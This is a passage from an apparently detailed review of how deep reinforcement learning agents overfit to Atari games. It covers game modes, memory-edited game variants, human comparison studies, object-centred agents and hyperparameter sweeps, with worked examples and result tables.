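Researchers also can't choose what the built-in modes and difficulty settings change. Freeway, for example, offers heavier traffic but no version in which all the cars stop. Testing a particular idea about what an agent has learned requires editing the game, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) did to create 32 variations of 17 games.

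### Using flavours to test an algorithm's settings

The studies above don't measure environment overfitting. A test of it must train each agent from scratch on the changed game, using algorithm settings chosen without reference to that game. Flavours could provide such a test.

1. Take the 48 games with more than one flavour. Try a number of settings on the default flavours and choose the one with the highest average over all 48 games.
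2. Freeze everything, including the network design, the frame skip and the way the agent handles rewards.
3. Draw one other flavour of each game at random. Drawing one per game keeps Asteroids, with its 65 alternatives, from dominating the result.
4. Train new agents from scratch on the drawn flavours with the frozen settings. Also train new agents on the default flavours, using fresh random seeds, to remove the luck involved in picking the winner.
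5. Search for the best settings on the drawn flavours, and train the winner there again with fresh seeds.

One way to put the scores on a common scale is to set random play to 0 and an older agent's score on the same flavour to 1. The older agent's settings would have to stay fixed throughout. The human-normalised score is unsuitable because the professional tester's results are for the default flavours.

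Suppose the results come out like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Default flavours | Drawn flavours |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen on the defaults | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Settings chosen on the drawn flavours | not needed | 0.95 |

The algorithm scores 0.40 lower on the drawn flavours than on the defaults. Of this gap, 0.25 remains even with settings chosen for the drawn flavours, so that part does not come from the choice of settings. The algorithm may have less of an advantage over the older agent on these flavours. The other 0.15 (0.95 − 0.80) comes from having chosen the settings on the defaults. This is probably an upper estimate, because the second group of settings was itself fitted to the drawn flavours.

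Researchers who only want to compare two algorithms can skip the last step. If both were tuned equally on the default flavours, and the new algorithm leads the old one by 0.20 on those but by only 0.05 on the drawn flavours, it has lost three quarters of its lead on nearly the same games, which would be a strong reason to doubt the original comparison.

Farebrother and colleagues have already run parts of this experiment. Their DQN agents learned Freeway m4d0 and Space Invaders m1d0 from scratch about as well as DQN learns the default games, as one would expect if DQN's settings were not closely fitted to the defaults. But two flavours are far too few to settle whether they were, and both belong to games that researchers had used for tuning since 2013.

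Rusu and colleagues chose new settings for every flavour because they worried that poor settings would distort their conclusions about the games, so their published scores don't show the effect of freezing the settings. But they ran the same 32 combinations on all 72 flavours, so their 4,608 runs should include the default game's best combination on every other flavour. Comparing those scores with the scores of each flavour's own best combination would show how much frozen settings lower performance in three games. With two runs per combination, the estimate for any one flavour would be noisy.

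### Why new games would be a stronger test

The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describes modes and difficulties as introducing a range of new environments. The scores on Freeway show that these are new enough for testing a trained policy, but they are much less new for testing an algorithm's settings.

The best value of a hyperparameter often depends on features that all flavours of a game share. For example, every flavour of Freeway lasts 2 minutes and 16 seconds and gives a point for each crossing. A discount factor that gives the next crossing the right weight in light traffic will probably do so in heavy traffic too. An algorithm could therefore pass a test on 48 sampled flavours and still be badly suited to a game with a different pattern of rewards.

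A rough calculation shows how much overfitting the test could miss. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten settings are equally good over all the games somebody cares about, but each setting's score on a particular game departs from that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of the ten on 48 default flavours will look better than it is by about

1.54 × 0.5 / √48 ≈ 0.11

Suppose a setting's departure on the default flavour has a correlation of 0.8 with its departure on another flavour of the same game. On average, 80% of the false advantage, or about 0.09, will carry over to the drawn flavours, and the test will reveal only the other 0.02. On unrelated games the correlation would be zero, and the whole 0.11 would disappear. The 0.8 is a guess, but the correlation could be estimated from runs that Rusu and colleagues have already done.

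Adding more flavours of the same games wouldn't help much, because each new one shares most of its features with those already in the test. The 414 flavours come from 48 games, so for this purpose they are worth little more than 48 independent tasks. The test also leaves out the twelve games that have only one flavour. These include Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, for which researchers have developed some of their most specialised methods.

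If an algorithm's advantage vanishes when the shields in Space Invaders start to move, it is unlikely to survive on a different game, so failing this kind of test would be informative. Passing would rule out only the narrowest kind of tuning, which is tuning to a game's default settings. Researchers have spent far less time adjusting algorithms to flavours than to the default games, but flavours would lose this advantage if they became the standard benchmark.

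## Experiments with edited games, and people tested on the same edits

Rusu and colleagues had to train a specialist on every flavour to tell how much of an agent's drop in performance came from the game being harder. Editing a game to make it easier takes less work. For example, if an agent still can't cross the road in Freeway when all the cars are stopped, its failure isn't due to heavy traffic.

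Nearly all of these experiments measure policy overfitting, because the agents rarely get to learn the edited game.

### Rewriting games and overwriting their memory

The source code of the original games isn't public, so a researcher who wants to change a game must either rewrite it from scratch or modify the original while it runs.

Toybox is a set of rewritten games, including Breakout and Amidar, that let a researcher set any part of the game's state directly. In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid, filling in boxes and avoiding enemies. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used an editable version of Amidar to examine trained deep Q-networks in three kinds of position: those an agent reaches by its own play, those it could reach but normally doesn't, and those the normal game can never produce. The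 agents made poor decisions in positions that differed only slightly from familiar ones, even though the researchers had not chosen those positions to make them fail.

Rewriting a game gives complete control, but each new game takes more programming, and the copy has to match the original closely for scores to be comparable. The alternative is to work out what each of the console's 128 bytes of memory does. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) used this information to give agents a list of the objects on the screen. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used it to change those objects while the original program runs.

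In Freeway, for example, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Bytes 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in a column. Some edits, such as keeping an enemy switched off, apply on every step, while others, such as a new maze, apply only when the game resets. The game can also overwrite an edit. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in bytes 21 and 50, but it recalculates byte 50 on every step, so only a change to byte 21 moves the paddle.

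The collection began with 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 it had more than 224 variations of 33 games, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

### Reading the opponent's paddle in Pong

The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can win easily by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and its score won't show that it is doing so.

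Importance maps highlight the parts of the screen that most influence a network's choice. For Pong agents, they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player, but they don't show how the agent uses each of them.

Delfosse and colleagues made a "Lazy Enemy" version of Pong. On each step when the ball is heading for the agent, their code writes the opponent's previous height back into memory, so the opponent stands still until the agent returns the ball. The ball moves as before, and the opponent should be easier to beat because it is often in the wrong place when it starts to move.

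Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm that improves a policy directly but limits how much each update can change it. PPO agents trained on normal Pong scored 16.0 on that game but −12.6 on the edited version. PPO agents trained on the edited version scored 18.1 on it, so the edit had not made the game harder to win.

In normal Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are rarely at very different heights, so some agents may have failed because the screen was unfamiliar rather than because they were following the paddle. Either way, their success depended on the opponent's paddle, which they didn't need to track to return the ball.

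Not every agent relies on the shortcut. In the 2025 tests, IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6 when the opponent stood still. Earlier work by the same group had found that hiding the opponent also lowered scores. But in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) hid the opponent from newly trained PPO agents that used the screen, and their average score stayed at 17. An agent that uses both the paddle and the ball might cope with a hidden paddle, which gives it no information, but not with a frozen one, which gives it wrong information.

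### Six algorithms on 32 edits

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extended these tests to six algorithms, 17 games and 32 edits. (The text gives 30 edits in one place, but its full list has 32.) The algorithms were DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. The researchers downloaded most of the agents from public collections. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, with sticky actions, on the original games only.

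The table gives scores before and after some of the edits.

| Game | Edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing | the player's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway | all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders | shields move three pixels right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
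| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Star Gunner | no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

Some of these failures are hard to excuse because the edits were so minor. People often don't notice when the shields in Space Invaders move by a few pixels, but a three-pixel shift reduced DQN's score by 89%, and a one-pixel shift reduced it by 69%. Changing a boxer from white to red doesn't affect how it fights, but after that change all six algorithms went from winning comfortably to losing narrowly.

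Similar edits can have very different effects. M-DQN, which usually scored 34 on Freeway, scored 40 when the cars stopped at the edge of the screen but 0.4 when they stopped on the road. Turning all the bricks in Breakout red did not hurt DQN, which scored 144, compared with 123 before the edit.

### Forty minutes with a joystick

To claim that an edit makes a game easier, researchers need to know how well people play the edited version. Researchers in the 2025 study recruited English speakers aged 18 to 73 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight per game. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played an edited version for 15 minutes. The study covered 15 games, with one edit for each.

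The researchers compared each player's scores before and after the edit, after subtracting what random play earns:

change = [(edited score − random on edited) − (original score − random on original)] / |original score − random on original|

Random play scores about −20 on both versions of Pong, so DQN's fall from 19 to −15 is a fall from about 39 points above random play to about 5. The relative change is (5 − 39) / 39, or −87%.

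People improved on 13 of the 15 games, and by a large amount on 11. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the edit adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for robbing a bank. They did clearly worse on the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, though the deep agents' performance fell much more.

IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the paper reports even larger drops for the other deep agents. But C51's score rose from 7,766 to 81,812 on the edited version of Asterix, and M-DQN's score rose from 33 to 181 on edited Bowling.

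The researchers chose the 15 edits partly by looking at the results. They wanted edits on which most agents had already done worse and on which they expected people not to do much worse. Choosing edits this way was reasonable for checking whether the agents failed because the games had become harder, but it makes 10 out of 15 a poor estimate of how often agents fail on easy edits.

The order of play probably helped the people, because everyone played the edited game last, after at least 25 minutes on the original. They could also keep learning during the 15-minute final test, while the agents' networks no longer changed. A control group that played the original again in the last session would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. Fatigue may have lowered people's scores, since most of the Ms. Pac-Man players were already scoring a little less in the first test than in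 practice.

The measure also compares how much scores change, not how well each player plays. In the smaller 2024 study, which tested at least three people per game, people averaged −13.7 on normal Pong and −12.2 against the lazy opponent. That 1.5-point gain counts as an improvement of about 24%, because their normal score was only six points above random play. PPO's fall to −12.6 counts as a 79% loss, although that score is about the same as the people's.

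### Experience from outside the game

A person starting to play Freeway already knows that a parked car is harmless, while an agent has seen only moving cars. But the agent has had 200 million frames of practice, about 3,700 times as many as a person who trains for 15 minutes.

Despite these differences, the comparison can test whether a trained agent can do what a person can. Testing whether people are better at learning from the same experience would require people who had never seen a road, a boxing match or a ball. The paper leans towards the first interpretation, and it proposes building some human knowledge into the agents, such as the idea that a scene consists of separate objects.

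More training might even contribute to the agents' problem. In Farebrother and colleagues' experiments, DQN's scores on unfamiliar flavours of Freeway rose early in training and later fell. Testing the 2025 agents at intervals during training would show whether their scores on easier games follow the same pattern.

The contrast between people and machines is less clear for IMPALA. Across the full set of edits, its interquartile mean stayed above the professional tester's score on the original games. But it scored zero on the edited versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest, so an average above human level is of little use to someone who needs an agent to work on one of those.

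It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. The paper attributes this to differences in network design in one place, and in another suggests that the cause was how IMPALA collects experience and updates its policy. The main text says that only IMPALA used a larger network than DQN's, but the appendix says that PPO also used an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference, because PPO did much worse.

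### Edits that take away the agent's points

An edit that makes a game easier for people can leave an agent with no familiar way to score. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. The player earns points for punching monkeys and for reaching the joey, and agents learn to stay and punch. When an edit removes the monkeys, a person walks to the joey, but an agent that has never done this scores zero.

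Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on the edited games, using a software library's default settings. This allows a comparison like the one with specialists on flavours. The agents trained for only 10 million frames.

| Game and edit | PPO, original game | Same agent, edited game | PPO trained on the edited game | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
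| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 → 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 → 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

On Boxing, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, agents trained on the edited games did nearly as well on them as PPO does on the originals. The losses of agents trained only on the originals are therefore clear cases of policy overfitting. On Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the easier version scored nothing. Removing the enemies made these games harder to learn, because an agent that explores at random may never earn a point to learn from.

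The 2025 paper describes such agents as misaligned because they do not pursue the goal a human player would recognise. That description fits Kangaroo, but the agents did what their training rewarded, so the fault lies as much in using points as a stand-in for rescuing the joey as in the learning algorithm. Making a boxer red or shifting a shield changes neither the goal nor how to reach it, so failures after those edits are better evidence that the agent learned something too specific about the screen.

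This retraining is the closest these experiments come to testing for environment overfitting. PPO's default settings worked about as well on several edited games as on the originals, but the edited games, like new flavours, are too similar to the originals for this to be a strong test.

### Agents that receive a list of objects

If agents fail because they learn patterns of pixels, giving them objects instead might help. An object-centred agent receives the positions of the player, enemies and other things on the screen, either as a list of numbers or as a simplified picture without the background. OCAtari extracts these positions from the console's memory.

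In the 2025 tests, object-centred agents coped well with changes of colour. When the boxer was turned red, ordinary PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, while the worst affected of the six object-centred agents fell from 94 to 80. Some of the six coped badly with changed rules. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, three scored zero, though another improved from about 30 to 41. SCoBots, which choose actions using decision trees, were the most robust, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study.

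Derstroff and colleagues traced part of the remaining weakness to the way these agents receive positions. Usually the software gives each object's coordinates measured from a corner of the screen. In Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right then produces different numbers on every platform, and the agent has to learn to move right again for each one. They measured positions from the player instead:

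relative position = object's position − player's position

The same arrangement of objects now produces the same numbers anywhere on the screen. The agents trained for 40 million frames on 13 games, using either a simple network or a transformer, a network that can relate each object in a set to every other. They were then tested, without further training, on shifted pictures and on ten HackAtari edits. The table gives the share of performance each agent lost.

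| Agent's input | Network | Loss when the picture shifts | Loss on ten edited games |
|---|---|---|---|
| screen pixels | DQN-style | 88% | 7% |
| positions on the screen | simple | 44% | 62% |
| positions on the screen | transformer | 50% | 30% |
| positions relative to the player | simple | 5% | 7% |
| positions relative to the player | transformer | about 1% | 4% |

Shifting the picture moves everything by the same amount, so subtraction yields the same relative positions and the agent receives exactly the same input as before. The small losses come from chance variation between episodes. The result for the edited games is more informative because most of those edits change how the objects relate to each other.

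Relative positions also improved scores on the original games. The transformer agent's interquartile mean rose from 0.54 to 1.10 of the human reference. The agent that used pixels scored 0.69.

### How the choice of edits changes the answer

An ordinary PPO agent's loss of 7% is far smaller than the collapse in PPO's performance in 2025, and much of the difference comes from the edits. The 2026 set has one edit per game, and several are mild, such as removing a single shield in Space Invaders or changing where the kangaroo starts.

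Four of the ten edits also appear in the 2025 study, and the results are broadly similar on three of them. PPO failed in both studies on Frostbite with rearranged ice blocks (its score fell from 301 to 9 in 2025 and from 285 to 46 in 2026) and on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze (from 7,225 to 326 and from 3,907 to 466). It coped in both when the enemies in Amidar became pigs. The results differ only on Boxing with the fighters' positions swapped, where PPO's score fell from 99 to 57 in the 2025 study but showed no real change in the 2026 study. The 2025 agents had trained for five times as long, which may have contributed to the difference.

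The measured loss also depends on the choice of average. Derstroff and colleagues report an interquartile mean, but with a plain average of the ten per-game results, the pixel agent's loss is about 18%. The best agent in the study, which used relative positions and a transformer, lost only 4% overall but 91% on the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

The console's own modes came from people with no stake in the results. Edited games give researchers more control but lose that independence. The researchers behind HackAtari also build object-centred agents, and they choose which edits to write and report. Nothing suggests that they rigged the tests, and some results, such as the pixel agent's 7%, don't favour their own methods. But, as with flavours, an agent can look more or less robust depending on which few edits are reported. Researchers could avoid this by testing on every edit or by drawing a random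 sample before looking at any scores.

The edits are also public, so researchers can tune agents to them, as they can to the original games. The 2025 paper acknowledges that agents may overfit to its variations as they become popular, but argues that an agent trained only on the originals that solves enough variations of a game has probably learned what the game is about. That argument holds only if the agent's designers haven't used the variations to choose between versions of it. Training on the edits, which HackAtari also allows, would make them useless as a test unless researchers held some back.

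An agent that handles edited games without training on the edits can still depend on decisions about individual games. Relative positions work only if they are measured from the right object, which Derstroff and colleagues pick by hand for each environment. In Tag, a simple chasing game they wrote for the purpose, the agent made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were measured from the player, and 0.7 when they were measured from an irrelevant moving object. On most Atari games the player is the obvious choice. On a new task, choosing the object may take knowledge of the task or several rounds of trial and error, and that search is another form of tuning.

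## Hyperparameter sweeps: whether settings carry over

In Castro's example, changing the hyperparameters reversed the result of a comparison between SimPLe and Rainbow. Researchers have since run sweeps, training agents from scratch with thousands of settings to see whether a value that works well in one game or for one length of training also works in another. Each agent is trained on the game it plays, so sweeps test how well an algorithm's settings suit its tasks and can't reveal brittle policies.

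### Two verdicts on Rainbow

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) trained SimPLe to predict a game's next frame and reward. Its policy learned almost entirely from those predictions, with about 15 million simulated decisions for 100,000 real ones. Based on the scores in their tables, its first version beat Rainbow on 23 of the 26 games.

Kaiser and colleagues tried to tune Rainbow by searching over five of its settings, but only on Pong and in runs of a million decisions, ten times the benchmark's limit. They ended up with the values Rainbow already used for runs of 200 million frames. With those values, Rainbow only collects experience for its first 20,000 decisions, then updates its network on every fourth decision. It therefore makes 20,000 updates in a run of 100,000 decisions.

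van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, kept the algorithm and changed its settings. Other researchers call the result Data-Efficient Rainbow.

| Setting | Rainbow | Data-Efficient Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Decisions between updates | 4 | 1 |
| Return length | 3 | 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 |
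| Convolutional layers | 3 | 2 |
| Units in the hidden layer | 512 | 256 |

The new version makes about 98,000 updates in the same 100,000 decisions. The return length n is the number of real rewards that go into each training target before the network's own estimate takes over:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (estimated value n decisions later)

With a longer return, a reward affects the estimates for earlier decisions sooner, but the targets are noisier.

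The next table gives scores after about 100,000 decisions on six of the games.

| Game | Rainbow, as Kaiser and colleagues ran it | SimPLe, first version | Data-Efficient Rainbow | SimPLe, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 291 | 405 | 740 | 617 |
| Breakout | 3.3 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 16.4 |
| Freeway | 0.1 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 16.7 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 1,019 | 17,257 | 14,346 | 14,863 |
| Pong | −19.5 | 5.2 | −19.3 | 12.8 |
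| Road Runner | 524 | 5,169 | 9,600 | 5,641 |

With the new settings, Rainbow's score on Road Runner rose from 524 to 9,600, above the human reference of 7,845. The new settings didn't help on Pong or Breakout. The two Rainbow columns come from different software, but van Hasselt and colleagues also ran the old settings and found them poorly suited to such short runs.

Data-Efficient Rainbow beat the first version of SimPLe on 16 of the 26 games in the paper's table (17 according to the text). Its median human-normalised score, calculated from the same table, was 0.16 against SimPLe's 0.10, although the lead given in the text is only about 25%. SimPLe had the higher mean, 0.36 to 0.29, mostly because it scored 2.8 times human level on Krull. Kaiser and colleagues later trained SimPLe's predictive model for five times as long, after which the two agents won 13 games each.

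The first comparison was therefore poor evidence that learning a model of the game makes an agent more efficient, since Rainbow caught up without one. Most of the improvement seems to have come from more frequent updates. When van Hasselt and colleagues went back to updating on every fourth decision, performance fell further than when they shortened the return from 20 steps to 5. Even with the shorter return, Rainbow did about as well as SimPLe. The researchers say they did not tune the agent exhaustively and expect further tuning to improve it.

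### 108,000 runs on 26 games

One reversal could be bad luck with one algorithm. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, including Castro, 2024) reports a systematic search for the same problem. The team used two agents whose designers had optimised them for Atari 100k: Data-Efficient Rainbow and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN. They trained both on the 26 games, with five random seeds, at two training lengths, 100,000 decisions and 10 million decisions (40 million frames). They count 12 hyperparameters, but their full list of what they varied has 21 entries because it separates items such as the widths of different kinds of layer. In total they made about 108,000 training runs.

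To summarise so many results, they defined a score called Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC). For a comparison between games, it works like this:

1. In each game, rank the values of one hyperparameter from best to worst. Values whose error ranges overlap get an averaged rank.
2. For each value, subtract its best rank from its worst rank across the games, and divide by the number of values minus one.
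3. Average the results over all the values.

Suppose a hyperparameter has three possible values, which rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another. The first and third values each move by two places and the second doesn't move:

THC = (2/2 + 0/2 + 2/2) / 3 = 2/3

If a hyperparameter's settings rank in the same order in every game, its THC score is 0. A high score means researchers will probably have to tune that hyperparameter again.

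Every score comparing the two agents was below 0.5, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that the best settings mostly carry over from one agent to the other. Batch size and return length had the highest scores in the longer runs, so they are the settings most worth checking when switching agents. The best settings mostly did not carry over between the two training lengths, and they carried over least between games.

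However, scores aren't directly comparable across these three cases, because THC depends on the largest change in rank, and more games give more chances for a large change. Ignoring ties, two random orders of five values would score 0.4 on average, while 26 random orders would score almost 1. A score a little under 0.5 between two agents is therefore weak evidence of agreement, and part of the high score between games is due to the number of games rather than greater disagreement.

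The results for individual hyperparameters are stronger evidence that settings don't always carry over between short and long runs. The most important ones to retune were the update period (the number of decisions between updates) and ε, a constant in Adam, the method that adjusts the network's weights. Adam divides each adjustment by a running measure of how sensitive recent errors were to that weight, and ε prevents division by zero. Few researchers tune ε, yet Data-Efficient Rainbow did best with a value below 0.00015 in short runs and with 0.015 in long ones. Updating on every decision was best in short runs, but updating on every sixth decision did substantially better in long ones. The narrowest convolutional layers went from worst in short runs to best in long ones.

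The differences between games were just as large. In the long runs, a batch size of 4 was the best choice for DrQ(ε) on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and the worst on nearly every other game. A discount factor of 0.99 was best for Data-Efficient Rainbow on 12 games and worst on Private Eye. On Gopher, changing the return length from the standard 10 to 1 multiplied its score by about 28, and reducing the batch size from 32 to 4 multiplied it by about 4.5. Picking the best of many results exaggerates such gains, as the earlier calculation of selection bias showed, but luck is unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference.

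Obando-Ceron and colleagues think these results cast doubt on the common practice of tuning on three to five games and testing on the rest. With so few tuning games, the chosen setting can easily be bad for many of the other games. This makes an algorithm score lower on the test games than it could, and makes the result depend on which games the researchers used for tuning. It doesn't inflate the test scores, which is the problem that separate tuning games are meant to prevent.

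They also conclude that no single group of settings will ever perform well on every game. Their evidence supports this for the two agents they tested, but a ranking doesn't show how much the scores differ. If the best and second-best values score 1.00 and 0.98, a change in their order hardly matters.

### Letting the agent choose

If the best value differs between games, an algorithm could find a value for each game, as Agent57 does with its discount factor. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) replaced each of four standard choices from Atari research with a method that adapts during training. Their agent, A2C, is a version of A3C in which all copies of the game contribute to each update together. They trained it separately on 57 games with eight seeds.

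| Usual choice on Atari | Adaptive replacement | Effect of the replacement on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every action four times | The agent chooses how long to repeat it, up to six times | Almost as good |
| Fixed discount factor | Training adjusts the discount factor | Slightly better |
| Clip rewards to between −1 and 1 | PopArt rescales the value estimates | Clearly worse overall |
| Small grey frames, stacked in fours | Full-size colour frames and a network with memory | Better |

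PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns, and the network learns a standardised value n:

estimated value = μ + σn

The network then works with numbers of a similar size whether a game awards single points or thousands. When μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer to keep the network's estimates the same.

Clipping performed significantly better than PopArt on average, although PopArt did much better on several games, including Centipede. Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping not only puts rewards on a common scale but also makes the agent pursue frequent rewards instead of large ones, which is a good strategy in many Atari games. If so, clipping builds knowledge about Atari into the agent, perhaps unintentionally.

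The agent learned widely different discount factors for different games, which agrees with the sweep. On Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, it learned to look nearly 1,000 decisions ahead or more, while on Surround and Double Dunk it looked less far ahead as training went on.

Hessel and colleagues then ran the fully adaptive agent and one with all the usual Atari choices on 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where an agent controls simulated physical bodies. They tuned neither agent for the new tasks. They removed the image-processing layers, because the agents received measurements instead of pictures, and changed the output to represent continuous movements. The adaptive agent did much better on average and was rarely worse. On average, it also beat an A3C agent that other researchers had tuned for this suite, although A3C did better on a few tasks.

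A2C's usual design choices were competitive on Atari but did poorly on the new tasks. This is one of the more direct demonstrations of environment overfitting, provided that A2C is meant to work on both kinds of task. However, the experiment on the new tasks changed all the components at once, so it doesn't show which one caused the poor results. Reward clipping and frame shrinking can't have been the cause, because the rewards were already between 0 and 1 and there were no frames to shrink. The fixed action repeats and discount factor are more likely causes.

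The adaptive methods also have settings, such as how fast the discount factor changes. Hessel and colleagues set these once and did not change them for the new tasks. They argue that tuning the original choices by hand would be a poor substitute, because those choices interact. For example, if the agent repeats each action for longer, each decision covers more time, and a discount factor that was right before makes the agent look too far ahead.

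### Putting a number on the need for tuning

Adkins and colleagues propose a measure called sensitivity, which is how much an algorithm's score drops when it uses shared settings instead of settings tuned for each environment. To put environments on a common scale, they subtract the 5th percentile of all scores observed in an environment from each score, then divide by the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles.

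Some rearranging shows why sensitivity belongs next to the usual benchmark score:

score with a shared setting = score with per-environment tuning − sensitivity

Take an algorithm and two modified versions of it (the numbers are invented).

| | Tuned per environment | Sensitivity | Best shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Version A | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Version B | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

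If the settings were tuned separately for each environment, a paper would report the same improvement for both versions. With one setting for all environments, version A would still improve on the original, but version B would do worse than the original.

Adkins and colleagues tested versions of PPO that normalise its inputs or estimates, partly because researchers had presented some of these methods as a way to make tuning easier. The versions that raised PPO's tuned score also made it more sensitive to hyperparameters, while the others had little effect on either. Adkins and colleagues suggest that some published improvements may come from greater reliance on tuning.

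They tested this on simulated robots, not Atari games. They used Brax, a physics simulator fast enough for them to complete 4.3 million training runs, with 200 for each of up to 625 settings. Obando-Ceron and colleagues needed two to four hours on a graphics processor for each Atari run of 100,000 decisions. At that speed, testing one algorithm with 625 settings, 200 times each, on 26 Atari games would take one processor between 740 and 1,500 years.

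The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark, from Patterson and colleagues, costs much less because it doesn't look for the best setting in each environment. It has four steps:

1. Run every setting a few times in every environment.
2. Convert each score to the share of all the scores in that environment that it beats.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average over all the environments.
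4. Run that setting many more times, perhaps 100, and report only those scores.

Patterson and colleagues tested an agent similar to DQN on six small control tasks, and it looked reliable when they tuned it for each task. With one shared setting, it did worse than random play on Cliffworld and Lunar Lander, because the best compromise across the six tasks sacrificed performance on those two. The four algorithms they compared ranked in the same order whether tuned per task or given a shared setting. They also applied their shared-setting benchmark to the 28 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, but not to Atari.

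Part of the case for sharing one hyperparameter setting across tasks is that tuning on each task separately can make comparisons unreliable when there are few runs. In one study, researchers ran four algorithms 250 times for each setting and task to establish their true ranking, then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned on each task with fewer runs. With three runs per setting, the simulated papers got the ranking wrong 47% of the time on the task Acrobot and 7% of the time on the easier Cartpole. With 30 runs, the error rate on Acrobot was still 22%. Atari researchers often use five runs or fewer, though these error rates may not apply to Atari.

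Both measures still depend on the researcher's choices. An algorithm will score low on sensitivity if the researchers try only a few similar settings. In their guide to experiments, Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend plotting performance over a wide range of values. A fairly flat curve means a user can expect to find a workable value easily. They insist that researchers should use such a plot to understand an algorithm, not to search for record scores.

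### Defaults that recover half of the gain

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten algorithms that learn only from a fixed collection of recorded play. They used 114 collections, half of them from Atari, and tried up to 200 settings for each combination of algorithm and collection. The results may not hold for agents such as Rainbow, which gather their own experience during training.

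In 92% of the combinations analysed, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds. Rerunning one setting with new seeds therefore leaves out the larger source of uncertainty. Tuning also changed how the algorithms ranked. On 49 datasets from robotics and other control tasks, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ after a full search of settings for both. On the Atari datasets, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 settings, although the best scores continued to rise. One of the simplest methods, which imitates the better recorded games, ranked first on Atari.

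On Atari, the learning rate affected scores more than any other hyperparameter, for every algorithm tested. The 2024 sweep measured something different, so this result is compatible with its finding that other settings stood out. The learning rate can have a large effect even if the same value is best in most games, in which case researchers need to set it carefully only once.

Omi and colleagues also tested whether good settings carry over to new tasks. For each hyperparameter, they took the best 10% of runs on one group of environments and used the median value as a new default. They then tried these defaults on 25 environments that had played no part in the choice. On a scale where 1 is the level of the recorded play, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with a software library's existing defaults, 0.70 with the new ones and 0.93 with full tuning. The new defaults therefore recovered half of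 the benefit of tuning without a single trial on the new task:

(0.70 − 0.47) / (0.93 − 0.47) = 0.5

This makes the conclusion of the 2024 sweep seem less discouraging. The best value of a hyperparameter may differ from game to game while the ranges of good values overlap, so a compromise value can do fairly well on a game nobody has tuned for. The other half of the gain depended on tuning for the particular task.

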